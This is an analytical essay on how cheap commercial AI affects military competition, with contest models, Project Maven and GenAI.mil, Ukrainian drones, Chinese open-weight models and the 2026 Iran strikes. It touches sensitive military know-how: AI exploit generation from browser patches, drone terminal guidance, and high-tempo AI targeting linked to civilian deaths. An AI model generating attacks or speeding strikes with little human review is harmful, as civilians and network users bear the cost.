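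Prices are falling even faster than models are spreading. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is steepest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up.

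A military that is behind could save a lot of money by waiting. At the initial rate of decline, it would pay about a third of the original price after three months and less than an eighth after six. The leader would have paid the full price for a few months of exclusive use. These prices cover using a model but not training it, which a follower can skip if it can download the model. If scores were all that mattered in war, this would be very strong evidence that commercial spread makes a lead worth less.

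### What a lag in scores leaves out

Raschka's comparison begins when a company offers its model to the public. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figures would therefore understate the lead of a government with access to those models.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, which probably explains the difference. In military use, models will face problems their developers have not seen, so the longer lag is probably the better guide.

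Having a copy of a model is also not enough to run it. A Tom's Hardware article, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open-weight model, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI processors for running it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top closed model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below it. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate this difficulty.

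A great power can easily find 64 processors, but it may want to run thousands of copies of a model at once. China has less compute for this, partly because of American limits on chip sales. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This compares two sites, not two countries, but it shows how two states could have nearly equal models and very unequal capacity to run them.

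High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An army also has to adapt a model, connect it to its own data and train people to use it, which may take much longer than a rival needs to catch up in scores. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to field a new model. A rival that gets an equally good one three months later but needs only 18 months to field it will have it in service three months before the leader, despite having lagged in scores.

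### Why military gains may come slowly

Ding and Dafoe think Horowitz's first scenario sets too low a bar for saying that a technology has spread. A navy that buys one electric generator, for example, has not electrified. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power through many separate uses and through the productivity of the whole economy, and that both take decades. During that time, the armed forces backed by the strongest civilian industry gain the most. On this account, commercial development could make a military lead last longer.

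Their evidence is the history of electricity. The first industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but American factories did not get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned them around many small electric motors. Armed forces were also slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Heinrich Hertz showed in 1888 that radio waves could be reflected, but radar, which relies on this, became important only in the Second World War.

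Russia's experience illustrates their point about industry. In 1904 its forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first demonstration of electronic warfare. But Russia had a weak electrical industry and fell behind Britain in other applications. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, which had few civilian uses. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them. But a single electrical application could spread through a leading navy about as fast. The British fleet adopted radio in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Electricity took much longer to reach the other services and other uses, so a state could still gain an important advantage early from one well-chosen application. Britain gained such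 an advantage in the First World War by using radio intelligence to track German submarines and break German codes.

Railways may also be a poor guide to AI if Ding and Dafoe are right. They cite the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that railways did not contribute overwhelmingly to what the American economy could produce, and treat the railway as a transformative technology that was not general-purpose. Rail networks could spread quickly because an army needed to master only one main use, moving people and supplies.

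AI could spread through armed forces faster than electricity did. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given AI score has been falling 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973. A lower price removes one cause of delay, but it would have done little to change the minds of naval officers who disliked radio. If the delay is mainly organizational, a state's lead depends on how many people in its industry and armed forces know how to use AI, and a rival can't download that knowledge. But a government that accepted this account would have little reason to panic over a three-month lag, and would probably do better to train engineers than to start a crash program.

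### Effort in a contest

Commercial spread may make a military lead worth less, but it also narrows the gap between rivals, and closely matched rivals often try harder. A simple model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock can be used to weigh these two effects against each other. In the model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth V. The stronger state spends x and gets one ticket for each unit of effort. The weaker spends y and gets only θ tickets per unit, where θ is between 0 and 1. The stronger state's chance of winning is x/(x + θy), and the weaker's is θy/(x + θy). Each state raises its effort until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For the stronger state, this means Vθy/(x + θy)² = 1. For the weaker, it means Vθx/(x + θy)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if x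 = y, so the two states spend the same amount, which is

Vθ/(1 + θ)².

With a prize of 100, effort depends on the gap as follows.

| Weaker state's effectiveness (θ) | Effort by each state | Stronger state's chance of winning | Prize below which closing the gap lowers effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 91 percent | 33 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 80 percent | 64 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 67 percent | 89 |
| 0.8 | 24.7 | 56 percent | 99 |
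| 1 | 25 | 50 percent | (no gap) |

When θ is 0.25, the weaker state has little chance of winning, so it spends little, and the stronger state can stay ahead without spending much either. If commercial spread then makes the two equally effective, each spends 25 instead of 16. Equally effective states each spend a quarter of the prize, so spread lowers spending only if it also cuts the prize from 100 to below 64. If the prize is proportional to how long a lead lasts, a lead that used to last twelve months would have to shrink to less than about 7.7 months for spending to fall.

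The effect of spread depends heavily on how far apart the states start. Between states that are already close, with θ at 0.8, closing the rest of the gap barely raises effort, and almost any fall in the prize outweighs that increase. In the model, spread is most likely to intensify competition when it suddenly gives a state that was far behind a chance of winning. If the three-month lag in public models were the whole difference between the United States and China, further spread would probably dampen their competition. If China's shortage of compute puts it much further behind, spread could intensify the competition.

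These results depend on strong assumptions. Both states value the prize equally, know how effective the other is, choose their effort at the same time and care only about average gains and losses. They compete once, the winner takes everything, and neither state can run out of money or negotiate. Real states get some value from weapons even if a rival has better ones, and they sometimes agree to limits. The numbers can be used to see which effects oppose each other, but not to predict a defense budget.

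A small change to the model accounts for the money that civilian AI saves both sides. Suppose civilian AI gives each of two equal states capability that would otherwise have taken 10 units of effort. With a prize of 100, each state then cuts its military spending by 40 percent, from 25 units to 15, but is as heavily armed as before, with 25 units of capability.

The result is different if military work itself leaks. If a quarter of each state's effort also benefits its rival, each spends 15, because part of its spending arms the other side, and each ends up with less than 19 units of capability. Commercial AI looks more like the free capability than the leak, because companies sell or give away their models while armies try to keep secret what they build on them. The civilian market may therefore reduce the cost of military AI more than the amount of it.

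### One race or many

The commercial spread of AI also lets more countries compete. Horowitz observed that AI is especially attractive to rich countries with small populations, because it lets them replace soldiers with machines. Israel was funding military AI to predict rocket launches and analyze video, and South Korea had developed a partly autonomous weapon to guard its border with North Korea. The American lead over China could become less valuable while AI becomes part of dozens of other rivalries.

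In the lottery model, if n equally effective states compete for one prize of value V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². With a prize of 100, two states spend 25 each, for a total of 50, while five states spend 16 each, for a total of 80. So as more states compete, each spends less on arms, but total military spending rises. If the new entrants have their own regional disputes, the total could rise further, because each dispute adds another prize.

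This objection has limits. A small state that buys cheap AI may only be replacing something more expensive, and greater equality between states could protect some of them from attack by stronger neighbors. But commercial spread could dampen military competition between the United States and China while stimulating it elsewhere, so any claim that it dampens competition needs to specify which competition.

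### Could a short lead be decisive?

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If superintelligence let one state dominate all others, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a ten-year lead, provided the leading state could act within three months.

Horowitz accepted that being first would matter if it locked in economic or military leadership. He thought this unlikely because the advance would have to come as a single distinct step and give one country a large enough lead to secure its position before others caught up. Open-weight models have so far trailed closed ones by months, which gives his view some support. But that lag may not hold for a system that could speed up its own development, so it is weak evidence about that case.

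The history of electricity gives another reason for doubt. Experts and journalists in the late 19th century expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. As Ding and Dafoe recount, no such weapon appeared, and most of the real developments were in communications. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories, tests and trained crews, which would be hard to provide in a few months. An AI that could do much of the engineering would shorten this process, but it would still have to wait for materials and its owners' permission.

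Cyberattacks need much less physical preparation. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead is long compared with the time such an attack takes. But GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model, well behind the best closed ones, so an attacker did not need a lead to do this. The case is stronger evidence that AI can act quickly than that only the leader will have it.

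Even a small chance of a decisive lead can dominate a government's planning. In the lottery model, suppose an ordinary twelve-month lead is worth 100 and the weaker state is a quarter as effective as the stronger one. Each state spends 16. If commercial spread cuts the lead to four months and makes the states equally effective, each spends only about 8. But suppose both governments also see a 5 percent chance that a lead of any length would settle the rivalry for good, and value that outcome at 2,000. This adds 100 to the value of a lead both before and after the spread, so each state's spending starts at 32 and ends at about 33. Horowitz could well be right that a decisive lead is improbable, but commercial spread would still fail to calm a government that won't rule one out.

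## How civilian AI becomes military capability

The military-interest case holds if a government wants a useful military tool at the right price, even if nobody believes AI will give a decisive lead. Civilian customers lower that price by paying for most of the development work.

### The fixed-cost argument

Developing an advanced AI model is expensive, but adapting it to another use costs much less. Let F be the cost of developing the model, c the cost of converting the civilian product for military use, and B the benefit of the finished tool to the state. A state that must pay for everything itself builds the tool only if B is greater than F + c. If companies have already paid F to serve civilian customers, the state builds it whenever B is greater than c.

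Suppose F is 9, c is 1 and B is 3. Without a civilian market, the state would have to spend 10 on a tool worth 3, so it would choose not to. With a civilian market, it spends 1 for a net gain of 2, so the military tool exists only because of civilian demand.

The effect on military spending depends on how much the state wants the tool.

| Benefit of the tool (B) | Spending without a civilian market | Spending with a civilian market |
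|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (no tool) | 0 (no tool) |
| 3 | 0 (no tool) | 1 (tool) |
| 12 | 10 (tool) | 1 (tool) |

Without a civilian market, a state that values the tool at 12 would have paid the whole cost, so the market cuts that state's spending by 90 percent. A state that values the tool at 3 would have spent nothing, but with the market it spends 1. The military doesn't end up with less AI in either case.

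A security dilemma can arise with the same numbers. Suppose each of two rivals loses 2.5 in security if the other has the tool. A rival that converts gains 3 and pays 1, so it is 2 better off by converting, whatever the other does. But if both convert, each also loses 2.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off than if neither had converted. Without the civilian market, neither would have built the tool, and both would have been safer.

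Companies charge armed forces for their models, but the price can be low because many customers share the cost. If a government paid the same share of F as it contributes to Anthropic's revenue, which is below 1 percent, it would pay less than 0.09 on top of the conversion cost.

A more serious objection is that one model has many military uses, so a military could spread F, the cost of developing the model, across them. If each use is worth 2 after conversion, five uses are worth 10, enough to justify spending 9 on the model. A great power with hundreds of possible uses might have developed advanced AI without a civilian market, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. The civilian market would then matter mainly because it makes military AI arrive sooner and lets smaller states afford it.

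The argument also holds only if the conversion cost, c, is small. If c were 4, a state would not build a tool worth 3 even if the model were free.

### Project Maven and the steps of conversion

Project Maven is the best-documented American case of civilian AI being put to military use. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, uses image-recognition software to draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. A person checks them, and the system then compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order an attack and watch the result on the same screen.

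Converting civilian AI to military use begins with choosing a model. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 requires AI suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that the memorandum makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

Moving software onto military networks can take much longer. Security approvals take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only three to ten months, depending on the test. An army that waited 18 months for a closed model could therefore end up with something weaker than a model that anyone could download. Emil Michael has said that the work of integrating models into classified systems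 was the reason he could not simply switch on alternatives to the department's one supplier. That supplier was Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The model then needs military data. Maven's early software was trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and the current system was trained on millions of labeled images. Armed forces own a great deal of data but often can't find or share it. Hegseth's memorandum gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogs of their data, although the Department of War had already required these catalogs in May 2021.

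Connecting the software to sensors and weapons may be the hardest technical step. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, many in incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Much of the system's value probably comes from putting all the data on one map, which requires a lot of engineering but not much AI.

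The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested and improved the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how at least 21 companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. The exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. When the weather changed and the software became less accurate, soldiers worked with the developers to fix it and sometimes switched algorithms off.

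Soldiers also had to learn to use the system. Companies sent engineers to work beside them in exercises and on deployments abroad. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent program with its own budget line. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop (*Feinberg's new Maven directive*, 2026) that Maven had lacked formal training and enough compute because it was not yet a program of record. But she also thought it would have grown more slowly if it had become one earlier.

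Contracting also makes it harder to turn civilian AI into military capability. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but that its contract law and purchasing rules were among the largest obstacles to working with it.

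### How much does conversion cost?

Converting civilian AI to military use has been slow but inexpensive. Palantir's five-year contract for the Maven Smart System had a ceiling of $480 million in 2024, which the Pentagon raised to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. The higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of what the four largest American technology investors planned to spend in 2026 alone. The contract excludes much of the cost of conversion, including other contractors, soldiers' time, and the drones and satellites that supply the data. But these would have to be very expensive for conversion to cost nearly as much as the civilian industry behind it.

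Companies have sometimes paid part of the conversion cost themselves. Probasco's interviewees said some companies worked on Maven before signing a contract, or at a loss, because they believed in the mission or wanted to solve a hard technical problem. A company with plenty of civilian revenue can afford this more easily than a start-up can, so the civilian market subsidizes c as well as F.

The time needed to turn civilian AI into military capability is harder to reduce. Maven's image recognition reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, within a year of the project's launch. But the Maven Smart System had only about 20,000 users in May 2025, eight years after the launch. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

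The military benefit is less certain. Using Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a large reduction in staff even if AI accounts for only part of it, though the comparison is between an exercise and a war. In separate tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and did worse away from the deserts that dominated its training data. Maven could still make targeting much faster despite being less accurate, if people have time to catch its errors.

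### Products that need little conversion

Armies do a lot of office work, and civilian AI can do much of it with almost no modification. In December 2025 the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. It intends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Grok for tasks such as market research and managing supply chains, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

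The site spread much faster than Maven. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, and by June 2026 GenAI.mil had 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million staff had used it. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a further jump in September.

These numbers measure adoption, not military benefit. The department credits the site with cutting many tasks from months to days. Some service members liked it for writing memos and making slides, while others worried about invented answers or didn't think it made forces more effective. One defense official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The complaint is reasonable, but it also shows how little the products had to be converted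 for military use. Even modest benefits could add up. If two million people each saved an hour a week, the department would gain the equivalent of 50,000 full-time staff.

Software development and hacking are closer to combat and also need little conversion. A model that writes code for a bank can also write it for a navy, and one that finds flaws in a browser can find them on any military computer that runs it. The Chinese open-weight model that turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks had no special military version. The attacker still needs to know which networks matter and how to get into them, but the model needs no new sensors or weapons.

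Civilian language models can also be part of military systems. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) describe a demonstration in which Palantir combined battlefield data with an adapted open-source model from EleutherAI, a group with no evident military purpose. The system described the situation and proposed courses of action.

### Where civilian products fall short

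Trusilo and Danks also list Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that overlays computer images on the wearer's view, among civilian technologies that could serve in conflict with little or no change, but the US Army's experience suggests otherwise. Many soldiers who tested a version adapted for combat suffered headaches, nausea or eyestrain, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the program to the defense company Anduril. Discomfort is a bigger problem for soldiers than for office workers, who can take the headset off, because soldiers may need to wear it for hours while running and shooting.

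An enemy will also try to jam or deceive the product, for instance by disguising a tank. Commercial drone swarms can already fly in formation, but a military swarm has to reorganize itself as the enemy shoots drones down and to coordinate with crewed aircraft and satellites. Horowitz noted in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that commercial developers would not necessarily face this problem.

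Data about battles is scarce because major battles are rare and each is different. Developers can partly make up for this with simulation, including programs that learn by competing against each other. But a real enemy may not behave as the simulation's designers expect.

*The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), published in the Canadian peace-research magazine The Ploughshares Monitor, warned that adapted civilian AI could have unexpected weaknesses, which would make soldiers distrust it and could cancel any advantage. This concern has proved more justified for autonomous weapons than for office tools. The Pentagon is focusing its own work on the areas where civilian products are weakest. The seven leading projects in its AI strategy include swarms and AI agents for managing battles (Department of War, *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*). Early American efforts to field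 large numbers of cheap drones ran into unreliable hardware and supply shortages, which better civilian software would not have fixed.

Software can recognize an object correctly and still mislead the people using it. In 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers going home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If his account is right, the software identified the vehicle correctly but could not tell who was in it. Shabibi also examined Maven's early years in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased after Maven was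 introduced, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has converted civilian technology to military use faster than any large military did in peacetime. Its forces have used commercial drones, commercial satellite images and facial-recognition software from the American company Clearview AI. Its government adapted Diia, an app for public services, so that citizens could report what they saw of the war. Ukrainian factories made well over a million drones in 2024, largely from parts, many of them Chinese, that are also used in hobby drones.

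A small addition can overcome a weakness of civilian equipment, such as vulnerability to jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, but the signal often fails in the last few hundred meters, because of jamming or because the drone drops too low. Software on the drone can recognize the target the pilot has chosen and finish the approach without a signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The software can use small models that run on cheap commercial chips.

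If the hit rate rises from 15 to 75 percent, an army needs one fifth as many drones for each hit. The guidance is then worth buying even if it costs nearly four times as much as the rest of the drone. In the fixed-cost argument, this means B is large and c is tiny, so the spread of such systems is not surprising.

Free civilian software has also had military uses. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them into Russia and attacked bombers at air bases. The technology site 404 Media reported that the drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that hobbyists had started almost two decades earlier. Ukraine did not need the developers' help or permission to use it.

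The war is also reducing the shortage of data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield drone video since 2022, which developers could use to train AI. No civilian company has anything comparable, so this part of military AI may become more exclusive as the war goes on.

### Chinese military use of open-weight models

Chinese researchers have used both American and Chinese open-weight models for military work. In November 2024, James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters described a paper in which six researchers, some from institutes under China's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. The researchers called the result ChatBIT. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban because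 anyone could download the model.

ChatBIT is better evidence of intent than of capability. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount by industry standards, and the Llama model they built it on was already well behind the best models. There was no evidence that the Chinese military had put it into service.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, later gave the military a domestic alternative. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese military that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have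 needed 48 hours. Procurement notices, trade shows and academic papers tend to describe what people hope a system will do, so they show that the Chinese military wants to adapt civilian models but reveal little about how well it has done so.

The Chinese military did not have to pay for DeepSeek's or Meta's research, which supports the military-interest case on one important point. DeepSeek did not develop its models for the army, and Meta prohibited military use of Llama.

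### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Anthropic's model Claude, used inside Maven, reportedly assisted in the campaign. Air Force special operations also used machine-learning tools it already had, and its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, said one had saved a lot of aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

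How much of this was due to AI is unclear. The number of targets an air force can hit also depends on its aircraft, missiles and preparation. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) noted that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, well below the first day's total. The software had not become slower, so something else probably set the limit.

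The systems generated targets as intended, but hitting them did not make Iran give in or produce a clear victory. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

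On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials confirmed American involvement to several news organizations, whose reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its own findings. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so reviewers could spend longer than that on each target, but the rate gives some idea of the pressure they were under.

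Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent harm to civilians, so they don't get them. Commercial customers would not ask for such features either. A military that relies on civilian products benefits from years of work on reading documents and recognizing images, but it has to request and pay for features that matter only in war.

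### How one war creates demand for the next

Other governments learn about both B and c from a war. They see what a system can do in combat, and they can buy a version whose faults someone else has already paid to find. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that smaller wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition in this way, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

Orders for Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones came in quickly after Azerbaijan used them to destroy Armenian armor in 2020, and the manufacturer has since signed export contracts with more than 30 countries. Maven seems to be following a similar course. American forces used it to supply Ukraine with target coordinates in 2022, and NATO acquired a version in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. NATO had also taken part in an 18th Airborne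 Corps exercise in 2023, so the war in Ukraine was not its only reason to buy.

American planners also learn from other people's wars. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, attributes the Pentagon's large request for drones and other autonomous systems partly to the fighting in Ukraine and Iran. Michael says thousands of cheap systems now routinely fight each other in those wars.

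Skills spread along with products. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives the example of Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The attacks had begun to rise before those reports, so training in Ukraine can't explain the increase. The recruits also learned piloting rather than AI, but downloading software doesn't teach piloting or tactics.

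A disappointing war could in principle reduce demand for military AI. A government that studied the war in Iran might conclude that faster targeting is worth less than it had thought. But it might also conclude that it needs air defenses, dispersed forces and its own targeting system before someone uses one against it. States that see themselves as possible targets are likely to give the second conclusion more weight, because Iran did not surrender but was still hit by 13,000 strikes.

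### A test from civilian nuclear power

If civilian investment makes military programs cheaper, countries that received civilian nuclear technology should have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and statistically compared countries that received more and less assistance. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

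India is one of his cases. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Other countries had paid for much of F, and India had a reason to want a bomb and the scientists to convert what it had received.

The finding about threats fits the fixed-cost argument well. Cheap conversion makes no difference to a state that sees no benefit in the weapon, but it can be decisive for one that feels endangered. But the assistance may itself be partly a result of nuclear ambition, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help as cover. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

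Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) examined countries' energy programs instead of their assistance agreements, and found that the link between nuclear energy and weapons was overstated. Energy programs give a state more technical capacity. But they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons program easier to discover, and they leave the state dependent on foreign fuel and equipment, which makes sanctions more painful.

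Country counts support him. About thirty countries produce nuclear power, and more than twenty of them have no nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea built bombs without nuclear power plants. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all tested a bomb before they opened their first nuclear power plant, so civilian electricity customers cannot have paid for those first bombs.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things and because a rare event can become several times more likely and still be rare. Suppose assistance raised a country's chance of starting a weapons program from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 250. The risk would quadruple, but after ten years about 96 percent of recipients would still have no program.

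The comparison with AI supports Fuhrmann's mechanism more than Miller's restraint. Civilian AI makes military AI easier to develop, just as a research reactor makes a bomb easier to build. The effect is probably larger for AI, since a military headquarters can start using a language model within weeks, while a power plant does not produce a weapon. Miller's restraints are also much weaker for AI. International inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, and most countries have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty prohibits military AI, and a state does not risk sanctions by using a chatbot to plan its logistics. Dependence on foreign suppliers could still restrain some states, particularly those that need imported chips.

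Nuclear history is also a poor guide to how many states will convert civilian AI to military use. Building a bomb is a single momentous decision, and most governments have decided against it, whereas adopting military AI involves thousands of small decisions, most of which cost little and few of which are controversial. A defense ministry could reject autonomous weapons and still buy document software, maintenance software and image recognition, each for a good reason.

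## Can rivals tell a commercial build-up from a military one?

A government that sees a rival build a huge data center has to guess what it is for. If the government knew the customers were banks and software companies, it would have less reason to arm in response. Civilian demand might therefore calm a rivalry by giving each side an innocent explanation for its computers, although a government with military plans could offer the same explanation.

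### Forts, railways and data centers

Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends heavily on whether the weapons that protect a state also let it attack. A state that relies on forts becomes safer without threatening its neighbors, because it can't use forts to invade them. Jervis thought that a clear difference between offensive and defensive arms would come close to abolishing the dilemma. Peaceful states could recognize each other, have warning when a neighbor began buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. He admitted that many weapons are hard to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

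He also noted that new transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because only military motives can then explain them. Commercial demand can explain a railway that carries plenty of freight, and because of the AI boom, it can also explain almost any data center.

Telling civilian from military AI is a different problem from telling defensive from offensive AI. A rival might learn that a data center belongs to an army and still not know whether it will help intercept missiles or plan an invasion. But *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that the question of whether AI is civilian or military comes first. Scholars use "distinguishability" to mean how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military AI.

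### How suspicion responds to evidence

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's build-up is military, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then sees a missile silo, which is nine times as likely if the build-up is military as if it is commercial. The odds rise to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent. If it instead sees a data center that would look the same either way, its estimate stays at 20 percent.

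The data center has neither alarmed nor reassured rivals. Evidence nine times as likely under a civilian purpose as under a military one would have cut their suspicion that it is military to about 3 percent, but a building that could serve either purpose can't provide such evidence.

Whether ambiguity calms the rivalry depends on how much the observer fears a mistake. Suppose the observer loses 1 by responding to the build-up and L by failing to respond to one that turns out to be military. It responds when it thinks the probability that the build-up is military is greater than 1/L. Suppose also that a distinguishable technology looks like what it is, military or commercial, nine times out of ten. The observer then sees military-looking evidence 26 percent of the time, including some false alarms.

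| Loss from being unprepared (L) | Suspicion needed to respond | Chance of a response if the technology is distinguishable | Chance of a response if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 26 percent | 0 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 26 percent | 100 percent |
| 50 | 2 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

A fairly secure observer, with L at 2, never responds to an ambiguous build-up, so the civilian explanation dampens competition. An observer with L at 10 always responds, although clear evidence would have kept it calm about three quarters of the time. At 50, the observer is so frightened that evidence of this quality would not calm it. The civilian explanation therefore dampens competition most between states that already feel safe. This is a serious weakness in the dampening argument when it is applied to the United States and China.

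Reassurance is even harder over a period of years. Suppose an observer is certain that a data center is civilian today but sees a 5 percent chance each year that the government will turn it to military use. After five years, the chance that it has done so is about 23 percent, slightly more than the suspicion in the first example. An inspection today can't remove that risk. The observer would at least get some warning if conversion were slow and visible, but a military can start using a commercial language model within weeks.

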